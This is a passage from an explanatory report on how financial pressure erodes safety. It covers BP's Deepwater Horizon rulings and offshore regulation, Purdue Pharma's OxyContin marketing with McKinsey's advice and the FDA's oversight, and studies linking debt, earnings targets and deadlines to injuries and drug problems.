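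After a full trial, Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and assigned them 67%, 30% and 3% of the blame respectively. Courthouse News quotes his finding that BP's flawed decisions were "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money". According to PBS, he wrote that BP's failings, taken together, showed a "conscious disregard of known risks".

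One of his main grounds was the pressure test, about which he had evidence missing from the Commission's account. At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine phoned Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer on shore. Hafle told him that the test should not count as a success, according to Quimbee's *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig Deepwater Horizon*, but the work continued. The Commission had believed that the supervisors consulted nobody on shore about the readings. Neither man testified at the trial, and JD Supra reports that the court relied on notes from BP's internal investigation, which are weaker evidence than testimony under oath. If the notes are right, BP had almost an hour after the call to stop the work.

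BP said the evidence did not support the finding of gross negligence, the ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules* reports. The company asked Barbier to change his ruling or hold a new trial, partly because of testimony from an expert for the cement contractor. He refused, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Sticks To BP Gross Negligence Ruling*, which put the possible penalties at close to $18 billion.

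The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be grossly negligent without anyone in it deciding to risk lives for money. The evidence of motive also varies from one decision to the next. Guide mentioned the ten hours in his email about centralizers, so he was clearly considering time. The misread pressure test looks more like an honest mistake, because the people who accepted the result were on the rig themselves, and Anderson was among those who died. Less than a week later, BP's other supervisor, Bob Kaluza, was still defending the bladder effect in an email to colleagues, and BP's vice president for drilling replied with rows of question marks.

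Financial pressure could still have affected the test. If the crew had accepted that the cement was leaking, repairs could have taken many days and cost $1 million a day. They kept testing until they got a result that let them carry on. The National Commission thought they had assumed the well could not be leaking and looked for explanations that fitted that assumption.

BP was making a bad bet on average, as it had at Texas City. The disaster cost it tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, skipping a check to save one day made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a blowout by less than 1 in 20,000. Nobody at BP appears to have made this kind of estimate. The team's list of risks covered their effects on time and cost but not on safety.

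### What the companies measured

BP tracked about 10,000 items of spending on Macondo and compared the crew's time on each task with the fastest on record. It judged its drilling managers partly on how many days they needed to drill 10,000 feet. Macondo was among the slowest and most expensive 10% of comparable wells. Senior staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries of more than $200,000. In 2009, Guide's supervisor praised him for championing an "every dollar counts" culture, but also told him to bring his safety performance up to the level of his drilling performance.

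BP listed safety first on its evaluation forms and promised in its rules that nobody would be penalized for stopping work over a safety concern. But it measured safety mostly by counting injuries and safety meetings, much as it had at Texas City. It had no measure of whether an engineer's decisions made a blowout more likely, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it was paying for speed and personal safety but not process safety.

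Transocean had the same problem. Nine of the 11 men who died were its employees, yet it paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010. In its proxy statement the following spring, the company called 2010 its best year ever for safety, based on the rate and potential severity of incidents across its fleet. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The bonus formula may well have worked as Transocean designed it, because a large company can have fewer accidents than usual in a year when one of them destroys a rig.

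### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. BP had paid it a little over $34 million for the Macondo lease. The National Commission found that collecting revenue gave the agency a financial incentive to promote drilling, which was in tension with its duty to keep drilling safe.

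MMS also lacked the staff and expertise to check what companies told it. The chief counsel reports that the New Orleans district office, which handled Macondo, had one engineer to review several hundred drilling permits a year. MMS collected companies' predictions of underground pressures but did not review them. Most of its drilling rules were the same for shallow and deep water.

The agency had a chance to question BP's plan for the final steps. Its rules normally required the upper cement plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, and any exception had to be at least as safe. On 16 April BP asked to put the plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed. An official spoke to BP, accepted its reason and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. Unlike Boeing, which had kept the FAA from learning how powerful MCAS had become, BP told MMS where the plug would go. The agency didn't examine what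 that meant for the rest of the plan.

Interior's inspector general reported in 2008 and 2010 that MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies, including hunting trips and tickets to sports events. This is some of the most direct evidence of regulatory capture in the industrial cases so far. But both reports concerned other offices, and nothing suggests that gifts influenced the Macondo permits. An overworked official with little training in deepwater drilling could have approved the plug without an improper motive. The National Commission also blamed the oil industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger rules and more money for the regulator.

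The chief counsel did not think more inspectors on the rig would have prevented the blowout. The inspectors would have had no pressure-test rule to enforce, and the decisions that mattered were made in the last few days, many of them on shore.

### A break-up, partly reversed

Interior ordered the break-up of MMS in May 2010 and completed it in 2011. One new office collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement enforced safety rules. The split was meant to ensure that nobody responsible for collecting revenue or issuing leases also decided whether drilling was safe.

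On 10 July 2026, the interior secretary reversed half of that separation. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back into one agency, while revenue collection remains separate. The department said that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that merging them would advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It also argued that the reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the way MMS was organised.

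The National Commission called the industry's management failures the clear root cause, but it also counted weak government oversight among the root causes and recommended restructuring the regulator to protect it from political influence. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the Interior Department's merger of its offshore energy agencies could harm safety oversight. Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to examine whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and policing safety, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*.

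The people who inspect rigs still don't collect royalties, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the new agency's director is responsible for both leasing and safety, and so could face pressure to approve drilling quickly even without handling any revenue.

The department said in its July order that the safety reforms adopted after the disaster, including stricter well-control rules and standards for blowout preventers, "remain in full force and effect". However, Interior has changed its main well-control rule since issuing it in 2016, loosening it in 2019 and tightening parts of it again in 2023.

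How well the government enforces those rules will depend partly on staffing. The department reports more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year. The secretary told the new agency's director to expand and modernise the inspection programme and report on it within a year. Meanwhile, the administration has proposed cutting the combined staff of the two merged bureaus by 20%.

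## OxyContin: sales targets, a drug label and the agencies that checked them

Boeing and BP lost far more in their disasters than they had saved beforehand, but Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by the Sackler family, made money from the hazard itself. Its painkiller OxyContin was legal, but it was addictive, which made it dangerous even without shortcuts in engineering. A prescription brought in the same revenue whether the patient took the tablets as directed, became dependent on them or sold them.

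The safety processes for OxyContin were mostly warnings and reviews, including the drug's label, checks by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Purdue's own list of suspect doctors. People at Purdue repeatedly received evidence of danger, but they did little to change how they sold the drug.

### One sentence on a label

In the early 1990s Purdue depended on MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet that would soon face cheap generic copies. Purdue developed OxyContin to replace it. OxyContin slowly releases oxycodone, an opioid about 1.5 times as strong as morphine, so that one tablet should relieve pain for 12 hours. Each tablet therefore holds much more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller does. Anyone who crushed or dissolved an early tablet could take the whole dose at once.

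The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995. The label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", but no clinical trial had tested this. The idea was plausible for people who swallowed the tablet whole, because a slow rise in the drug's level gives less of a high, but it made no sense for a crushed tablet.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes this sentence as a cornerstone of Purdue's first marketing campaign. Purdue's marketing materials also relied on a 100-word letter to a medical journal to claim that the risk of addiction was "much less than one percent".

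OxyContin's approved label gave Purdue's sales staff a claim to repeat, even though regulators review labels partly to stop companies from making claims they can't support. In 2003 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that Purdue's overly aggressive marketing had made abuse of the drug worse. They also noted that Purdue had based its claim of low abuse liability on the FDA-approved label. The FDA had removed the sentence behind that claim in 2001, but the new label described OxyContin as a drug for pain needing round-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time", which helped Purdue sell it for chronic pain.

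Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the review of OxyContin, was working for Purdue about three years after the approval. Reviewers who may want to work in the industry have a reason not to antagonise companies in it. Wright's later job doesn't prove that he favoured Purdue in 1995, and an outsider cannot tell whether this incentive affected a particular sentence in the label.

### Paying people to sell

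Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996, and annual sales grew from $48 million that year to $1.1 billion by 2000. Prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001, while Purdue doubled its sales force and tripled its marketing spending. Much of the growth came from family doctors treating long-term pain unrelated to cancer, for which doctors had rarely used strong opioids.

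Purdue ranked doctors by how many opioids they had prescribed and sent its representatives mainly to those in the top 10 to 30%. Drug companies commonly do this because a visit to a busy prescriber is more likely to increase sales. With an addictive drug, though, doctors who prescribe recklessly or sell prescriptions also rank high.

Purdue's sales representatives earned bonuses for selling more. In the first quarter of 2014, more than 62% of them received at least $11,000 each, according to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors negotiated with the consulting firm McKinsey. Purdue also expected representatives to report doctors who seemed to be running "pill mills", practices that sold opioid prescriptions under the cover of medicine. A representative who reported a doctor risked losing one of their best customers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the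 representative is a worker with two tasks who is paid for only one.

The 12-hour claim created another conflict, because OxyContin's main advantage over cheaper painkillers was that patients took it only twice a day. In 2016 the Los Angeles Times reported that Purdue had known since before the launch that relief wore off in under 12 hours for many patients, who could then suffer withdrawal and cravings until the next dose. A doctor could respond by prescribing a third daily tablet or a stronger one. The newspaper found that Purdue told its representatives to steer doctors towards stronger tablets, which protected the 12-hour claim. Stronger tablets also brought in more money, and by 2009 the 80-milligram strength accounted for 40% of OxyContin revenue.

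### What happened when the tablets became harder to crush

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers between 1996 and 2001. Purdue's president, general counsel and medical director also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. For about the next five years, an agreement with the health department restricted how Purdue could sell the drug.

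In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin tablet with one that was harder to crush or dissolve. The change improved safety, and health officials had encouraged such designs. It also protected Purdue's business, because generic manufacturers could not copy the new version.

Sales began to fall immediately. Purdue studied the decline and attributed much of it to lost prescriptions for people who had been abusing the drug. The company already kept a list, called Region Zero, of doctors its representatives were not supposed to visit because they were likely sources of abuse. Those doctors' OxyContin prescriptions fell by 86% over two years, and Purdue attributed about 40% of the decline in 2010 and 2011 to doctors on the list. Most of the rest came from similarly steep drops among heavy prescribers its representatives still visited, which suggests that the list had missed many suspect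 doctors.

Making OxyContin harder to abuse had reduced Purdue's sales, so some of its earlier revenue must have come from abuse. Meanwhile, McKinsey was mapping where people abused the drug so that Purdue could predict and prevent abuse, but Purdue shelved that project around March 2012. In April, a member of the family that controlled the board asked an executive about the sudden fall in sales: "What are we doing to identify corrective actions?"

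### McKinsey's plan

McKinsey worked on 75 projects for Purdue between 2004 and 2019, for about $93.5 million. In 2009 McKinsey advised representatives to encourage one group of doctors to use extended-release opioids for patients who weren't already taking opioids. A Purdue executive told the consultants that year to recommend what would support OxyContin "regardless of what we think legal may or may not say", though he added that Purdue would consult its lawyers at the appropriate time.

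The restrictions from the 2007 case expired in January 2013, and in May Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways of increasing OxyContin revenue. The resulting plan, *Evolve to Excellence*, had three main parts:

- visit the doctors most likely to write additional OxyContin prescriptions
- give representatives less freedom to depart from the list of doctors
- find ways around the growing reluctance of pharmacies to supply the drug

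McKinsey expected better targeting to add more than $100 million a year in sales. Purdue's finance chief referred to a "McKinsey $220 million stretch target" in the 2014 budget. Purdue paid $7.45 million for the plan, so the plan had to deliver only a small part of the added sales to look worthwhile.

McKinsey used the same commercial prescription data to find these doctors that it had used to look for abuse. It now treated unusually heavy prescribing, a warning sign in the earlier project, as a sales opportunity. In 2010 one of its consultants had told Purdue that a few doctors accounted for a high proportion of prescriptions, some of them "for unclear reasons". Some of the doctors McKinsey later recommended visiting were writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar colleagues.

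A later McKinsey presentation, in 2016, highlighted a clinic where ten people had written almost 12,000 OxyContin prescriptions, more than twice as many as 1,261 prescribers wrote at a university teaching hospital. Purdue had put the clinic's owner on Region Zero in November 2014, after several reports about him, but its representatives visited his colleagues at least 1,500 more times by May 2018. The owner pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

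McKinsey had no control over Region Zero, but Purdue had given it a copy of the list in April 2010. In October 2013 McKinsey noted that Purdue would remove those doctors from the new sales lists. The following January, a McKinsey consultant told Purdue that some of them were still on the lists. Purdue later said that only a decision by its lawyers, not a report about a doctor, would remove that doctor. By default, Purdue kept selling until someone had proved the danger, much as NASA's managers kept launching shuttles after finding O-ring damage on earlier flights.

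McKinsey's advice on pharmacies shows more directly how safety checks became obstacles to a sales target. After settling with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) over improper distribution of painkillers, a large pharmacy chain began flagging suspicious prescriptions, such as those for 120 tablets or more or for patients who lived far away. It also stopped counting controlled drugs towards pharmacists' bonuses. McKinsey calculated that the chain accounted for 50 to 70% of the drop in OxyContin units between March and June 2013. It advised Purdue to talk to the chain's senior managers and explore sending the drug to patients by mail. McKinsey described this as helping patients who couldn't fill legitimate prescriptions, and some such patients surely existed. In a later document, it said that a mail service should check prescriptions. But mail order could also have weakened the chain's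 checks, which had just started to work.

By 2016 Purdue had also influenced software alerts that doctors expect to protect patients. It paid kickbacks to Practice Fusion, a medical-records company, whose software then showed doctors alerts designed to make them prescribe more of Purdue's drugs.

The *Evolve to Excellence* plan slowed the decline in sales but didn't reverse it. In 2017, when insurers were threatening to drop OxyContin, McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay them a rebate of about $7,000 each time a customer overdosed or developed an opioid addiction. McKinsey estimated the possible cost for seven large accounts at $52.8 million to $123 million. Purdue rejected the idea. The proposal would have made Purdue pay for a small part of the harm, as economists usually recommend, but the money would have gone to insurers in return for continuing to cover the drug.

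This case looks more like a deliberate trade of safety for revenue than the O-rings or MCAS do. By 2012 Purdue's own research had found that the lost prescriptions fitted a pattern of people diverting the drug to abuse, and the company then hired consultants to win back lost sales. Some of those sales would have gone to patients in real pain, so the plan doesn't prove that anyone wanted to supply addicts. Purdue was not a party to the statement of facts, and McKinsey had an interest in describing its own role as favourably as prosecutors would accept. Still, the statement quotes many emails from the time, which make it hard to believe that nobody could see the danger.

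### The FDA and its consultants

In 2008 the FDA had a chance to impose strict controls on prescribing. A new law let it require a safety programme for a risky drug, and Purdue was the first opioid maker it asked for one. McKinsey knew that a restrictive programme could greatly reduce OxyContin sales. According to a consultant's email, two board members told a Purdue executive to do whatever he thought necessary to "save the business".

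McKinsey's draft programme was nevertheless quite strict. It would have required doctors to train and obtain certification before prescribing OxyContin, and patients to enrol in a registry. Days before Purdue was due to submit its programme, the FDA told it to wait, because the agency wanted one programme for all similar opioids. Twenty-five drug companies formed a group to design it. The version the FDA approved in July 2012 made training voluntary and left out certification and the patient registry.

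The FDA had a sensible reason for wanting a common programme, since strict rules for one opioid could have led doctors to prescribe another, and independent experts had also favoured the idea. But the agency let the companies that would lose sales write the rules, waited more than three years for them, and got weaker controls than one company's consultants had drafted in a month.

McKinsey was also advising the FDA. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, identified at least 22 McKinsey consultants who had worked for both the agency and opioid makers. In 2011, at least four were working on a $1.8 million FDA drug safety contract while also working for Purdue. One of the Purdue projects involved writing scripts for a meeting with the FDA about giving OxyContin to children. In 2016, a McKinsey partner suggested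 telling Purdue about the firm's work on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, because it would be useful to the company "in opioids".

McKinsey had told the FDA that consultants who worked for the agency would usually wait two years before joining a "competitively sensitive" project. It didn't tell the FDA that consultants on the Sentinel contracts were also advising Purdue. McKinsey maintains that those Purdue projects weren't competitively sensitive. Its FDA work generally concerned the agency's organisation and technology, not particular drugs.

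Neither investigation identifies an FDA decision about OxyContin that changed because of this overlap. The conflict still mattered because the FDA was paying for drug safety advice from people whose other client wanted less regulation, and it didn't know to allow for their bias. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict, but the FAA knew who employed them.

In 2018, a McKinsey senior partner who knew of investigations into Purdue deleted Purdue files from his laptop. McKinsey dismissed him and another senior partner in 2021.

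### How many deaths did OxyContin cause?

Opioid deaths rose after OxyContin arrived, but medical organisations were also urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and factory jobs were disappearing from many towns. Purdue launched the drug nationwide, so to isolate its effect, researchers needed places where it sold poorly for reasons unrelated to local addiction trends.

In 1996 five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on special forms in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the state received the third. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Alpert and colleagues found in Purdue's launch documents that doctors in these states had told the company's focus groups they would rarely use OxyContin. The researchers who ran the groups advised promoting the drug only in the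 other states.

The economists compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups of states, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the other states) − (change in the triplicate states)

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a national shift in how doctors viewed pain. This works only if deaths in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without OxyContin, as they did before 1996. The triplicate states had higher overdose rates than the other states before the launch, but lower rates within a few years after it. In 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

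| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year in the other states | Increase over the estimated rate with triplicate forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The economists estimate that if the other states had been triplicate states when OxyContin launched, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid deaths over the whole period.

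Several checks support the result. Supplies of hydrocodone, another common opioid that the forms mostly didn't cover, were nearly identical in the two groups. Comparing only the largest states, or only states in the same region, gave similar or larger effects. None of the other five-state combinations the economists tried had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods.

All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, but the differences lasted. To find out why, the economists looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped theirs in 1994, just before OxyContin's launch. Deaths there rose as fast as in states that had never used the forms. This suggests that Purdue's marketing explains the gap, rather than a lasting habit of cautious prescribing. Because Purdue kept sending representatives to doctors who already prescribed a lot, a state with few such doctors in 1996 would keep getting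 fewer visits.

This part of the argument is less certain, because it depends on only two states. The economists also had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing, so they used payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44 to 71% higher per person outside the triplicate states.

A second study, *A Manufactured Tragedy* (Arteaga and Barone, 2022), explains that Purdue first aimed OxyContin at cancer pain, so its early marketing was heavier in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to drug abuse. An earlier version, *The Opioid Epidemic* (Arteaga and Barone, 2021), estimated that raising a place's supply of prescription opioids from fairly low (the 25th percentile) to fairly high (the 75th) increased deaths from prescription opioids by 89% and deaths from all opioids by 39%. These figures cover every prescription opioid, not only Purdue's, but they support the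 view that supply drove many of the deaths.

### The case for Purdue

Purdue's defenders point out that it sold only a small share of America's opioids. Prescriptions for all opioids rose from 76 million in 1991 to 250 million in 2010, according to *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*. OxyContin's 7.2 million prescriptions in 2001 were therefore probably between 3% and 10% of that year's total. A Purdue report from 2009 put OxyContin's share at 34%, but this is very unlikely to be its share of all opioids, because that would mean roughly 80 million OxyContin prescriptions a year.

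However, counting prescriptions understates the drug's importance, because one 80-milligram tablet contains as much oxycodone as 16 ordinary 5-milligram tablets. Purdue's marketing also seems to have helped its competitors, since persuading doctors that strong opioids are safe for back pain increases demand for all of them. After 1996, Medicaid prescriptions for other oxycodone products rose faster outside the triplicate states, although there had been no difference before.

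Purdue's lawyers have blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who obtained drugs illegally. Others emphasise demand. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton grouped overdoses with suicides and alcohol deaths as "deaths of despair", which they linked to worsening economic and cultural conditions. Alpert and colleagues found that suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease didn't follow the same pattern as overdoses, as they should have if despair explained the gap between the two groups of states. Their results also held when they allowed for unemployment. Despair could still help explain why some people and places were more vulnerable to the same supply of drugs, and Alpert and colleagues don't rule that out.

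The objection that is hardest to answer is that Purdue didn't sell heroin or fentanyl. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* divides the crisis into two periods. Annual deaths from prescription opioids rose from 6,500 in 1999 to 17,500 in 2011 and then levelled off, while deaths from illegal opioids climbed. By 2019, illegal opioids accounted for 73% of almost 50,000 opioid deaths.

Earlier research by some of the same economists found that many people switched to heroin when Purdue made OxyContin harder to abuse. Dealers later mixed fentanyl into the heroin, so OxyContin, launched in 1996, could still have been causing deaths in 2017 among people who no longer took it. The states' death rates fit this account. Before 2010, the gap between the states came almost entirely from prescription opioid deaths. Gaps in heroin and then fentanyl deaths appeared later, although the heroin gap wasn't statistically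 significant.

Alpert and colleagues also calculated that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. That figure deserves less confidence than the comparison between states because it requires guessing what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin, and even the triplicate states had some. The study also doesn't measure how much pain the drug relieved. But the evidence that OxyContin substantially increased deaths, at least until 2010, is strong. For the other companies in this history, no comparison group shows what would have happened without the financial pressure or the decisions it influenced.

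### Did the penalties exceed the profits?

Purdue and its affiliate agreed to pay more than $600 million after the 2007 guilty plea, and the three executives paid another $34.5 million. At OxyContin's 2010 sales rate of $3.1 billion a year, the drug would have brought in $600 million in about ten weeks. Purdue could keep selling the drug, and none of the money came out of its future sales.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, when it faced more than 2,600 lawsuits. It pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020. On 28 April 2026 a judge ordered it to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties, according to Particle.news' *Purdue Pharma Shuts Down as $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement Takes Effect*. The sum was largely symbolic because Purdue had only about $900 million for the first round of settlement payments, and its other creditors wanted that money too.

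The main question was therefore how much the Sacklers would pay. Sherman (2024) reported that they had received more than $10 billion from Purdue in the decade before the bankruptcy, and family members said about half had gone to taxes. In Shavell's model, a firm takes too little care when its assets are smaller than the harm it can cause. A company can put itself in that position by paying its profits to its owners, and Purdue made most of its payments to the Sacklers after the first guilty plea.

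An earlier settlement would have protected the Sackler family from lawsuits, including those of victims who hadn't agreed to it, but the Supreme Court rejected it in June 2024. The revised plan lets creditors keep their right to sue the Sacklers if they accept a smaller payment. Judge Sean Lane ruled in November 2025 that the plan met the legal requirements but "is not perfect", according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025).

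Purdue closed on 1 May 2026, and Knoa Pharma, a new company with a nonprofit owner, took over its business. The settlement totals about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers will contribute $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years. Most of the money will go to governments to treat and prevent addiction. Individual victims will share up to $865 million, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The plan also bars the business from marketing opioids or basing bonuses on opioid sales, HMP Global Learning Network reports. This removes the incentive representatives had to ignore suspicious doctors.

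| | Income | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purdue | more than $35 billion in OxyContin sales | more than $600 million after 2007, about $900 million in 2026, and its business |
| Sackler family | more than $10 billion in the decade before bankruptcy | $6.5 billion to $7 billion by about 2041 |
| McKinsey | $93.5 million in fees from Purdue | $573 million to states in 2021, besides its federal settlement |

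McKinsey lost money on Purdue, since its settlement with the states alone was about six times its fees, although that settlement also covered its work for other opioid makers. It is less clear whether the Sacklers lost money. If half of the $10 billion went to taxes, they kept about $5 billion, which is less than they have agreed to pay. But they received that money years ago and can pay the settlement over time.

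If the $5 billion earned 5% a year, it would have grown to around $9 billion by 2026. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* reports that the family pays $1.5 billion in 2026, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029. If the rest of the $6.5 billion arrives in equal instalments until 2041, all the payments together are worth about $5 billion in 2026, discounted at the same 5%. On these assumptions the family would be about $4 billion ahead, without counting anything it received before that decade. Legal fees, poor investments or further lawsuits could shrink the gain.

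No member of the Sackler family has faced criminal charges over OxyContin. The judge who sentenced Purdue criticised the government for approving the drug, missing signs of abuse and not prosecuting individuals. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence", according to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026).

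Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that on 28 October 2026 Judge Lane refused to stop the sale of a Connecticut mansion belonging to Richard Sackler, Purdue's former head, and his wife. The proceeds will go towards the settlement, and Lane did not rule out evicting the couple.

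## Whether financial pressure lowers safety on average

Investigators examined Boeing and BP closely because people had died, so the two companies are a poor sample for judging how financial pressure usually affects safety. After a disaster, investigators read a company's emails and find deadlines, budget cuts and worried engineers, but they rarely read the emails of companies that had the same deadlines and no disaster. Airbus was also racing to sell re-engined jets in 2011, but Congress did not collect evidence about the A320neo on the scale of the 600,000 pages it gathered on Boeing's 737 MAX.

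Suppose that 1,000 firms run dangerous plants, 900 of them are under heavy financial pressure, and one firm in 100 has a disaster whether or not it is under pressure. Someone who studies only the ten firms that had disasters will find that nine were under pressure, even though the pressure did no harm. They would discover that pressure was harmless only by checking the other 990 firms, where it is just as common.

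Case histories can show how a deadline led a supervisor to skip a check, but to find out whether pressure lowers safety on average, researchers have to compare many firms, including those where nothing went wrong. Disasters are too rare for most of these comparisons, so researchers usually count more common events, such as injuries, recalls and rule violations.

### Debt, cash and injured workers

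*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. Cohn and Wardlaw expected companies short of money to cut safety spending early, because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate.

The study compared injuries across years at each workplace that appeared more than once, which removes lasting differences between sites, such as a foundry and an office. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. At the sample's average of about four injuries per 100 employees, that is roughly one more injury a year for every 430 employees. The effect is modest, but larger than existing estimates of how much an OSHA inspection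 that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

Injuries rose after debt did and had no relation to later debt, so the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing. Bad managers could still cause both. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for changes in cash that had little to do with how well anyone ran a factory:

- a 2004 law that briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%
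- the credit freeze of 2007–2008, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then
- swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses

Across the tests, injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with more debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered the injury rate by an estimated 8 to 12%. The oil test is the weakest because only 19 of its companies were exposed to the price swings. An earlier study, however, found that companies with more debt had fewer OSHA violations. But its sample was small, and a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

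*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how a company is run. Safety for ordinary employees got worse afterwards, which the study attributes to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Similarly, the demands for cuts at Texas City came from people far from the plant.

Debt can affect customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt had more frequent and more severe product recalls. They too used sudden losses of cash, including those during the financial crisis, to separate the effect of debt from that of bad management. But a recall is itself a safety process, so the number of recalls depends on how willing a company is to admit to faulty products as well as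 on how many it makes. If companies short of cash avoid recalls, debt harms safety more than the study suggests.

### Just meeting the forecast

A company with plenty of money can also be under financial pressure. Analysts forecast each listed company's quarterly earnings, and even a small miss can lower its share price. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study of companies that met the forecast exactly or narrowly beat it, which are the most likely to have strained to reach it. Their injury rate was about 12% higher than that of other companies.

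UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. At the typical workplace, about 1 in 24 employees was injured in a year if the parent company met its earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, compared with 1 in 27 otherwise.

Among companies that narrowly met or beat earnings forecasts, Caskey and Ozel found more injuries where output per employee was higher and where discretionary spending had fallen. The higher output suggests that people were working faster or longer. Discretionary spending was a proxy for safety spending, which companies don't report separately. Caskey and Ozel also had to infer pressure from how close earnings were to the forecast. Some companies land within two cents of it by luck, which would make the effect look too small. A busy quarter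 might both raise earnings and tire out workers, which would make the effect look too large.

Most later studies had similar results. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injury rates were 10% higher at companies that short sellers were betting against, and that companies close to their earnings forecasts released 15% more toxins. Another study found that workplaces within easy reach of headquarters normally had fewer violations than less accessible ones, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet a forecast.

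Two findings complicate this. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, particularly where unions and internal controls were weak. Analysts may monitor companies as well as set their targets. Research from 2020 found that worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so we would expect safety to worsen based on Cohn and Wardlaw's results. One possible explanation is that the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts. Another is that the new owners plan to sell it in a few years and don't want a buyer to find a bad safety record.

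### Deadlines at the FDA

Regulators can face schedule pressure too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to help fund its reviews, and the agency has worked to deadlines in return. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Those drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new warning of serious risks.

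The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter's team corrected them and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems. Because withdrawals are so rare, reclassifying a few drugs can noticeably change the result, which makes this weaker evidence than the injury studies. But the harm is more serious, and the finding suggests that a deadline can affect a review even when the reviewers earn nothing from the product.

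### Airlines before and after deregulation

The US government limited price competition between airlines until 1978. Accident rates had been falling for decades, and they did not rise after deregulation. Many people had feared that airlines would spend less on safety, as Rose recounts in a review of the research.

That doesn't show that profits are irrelevant to safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. The average airline in the sample had a fatal accident only about once in six years, so she counted every accident that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage. She modelled the expected number of accidents at an airline in a given year as

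expected accidents = departures × exp(*b*₁ × last year's profit margin + *b*₂ × average flight length + …)

The other terms control for the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan flights, and anything that changed for all airlines in a given year. Using the previous year's profit keeps the cost of a given year's crashes out of the profit figure.

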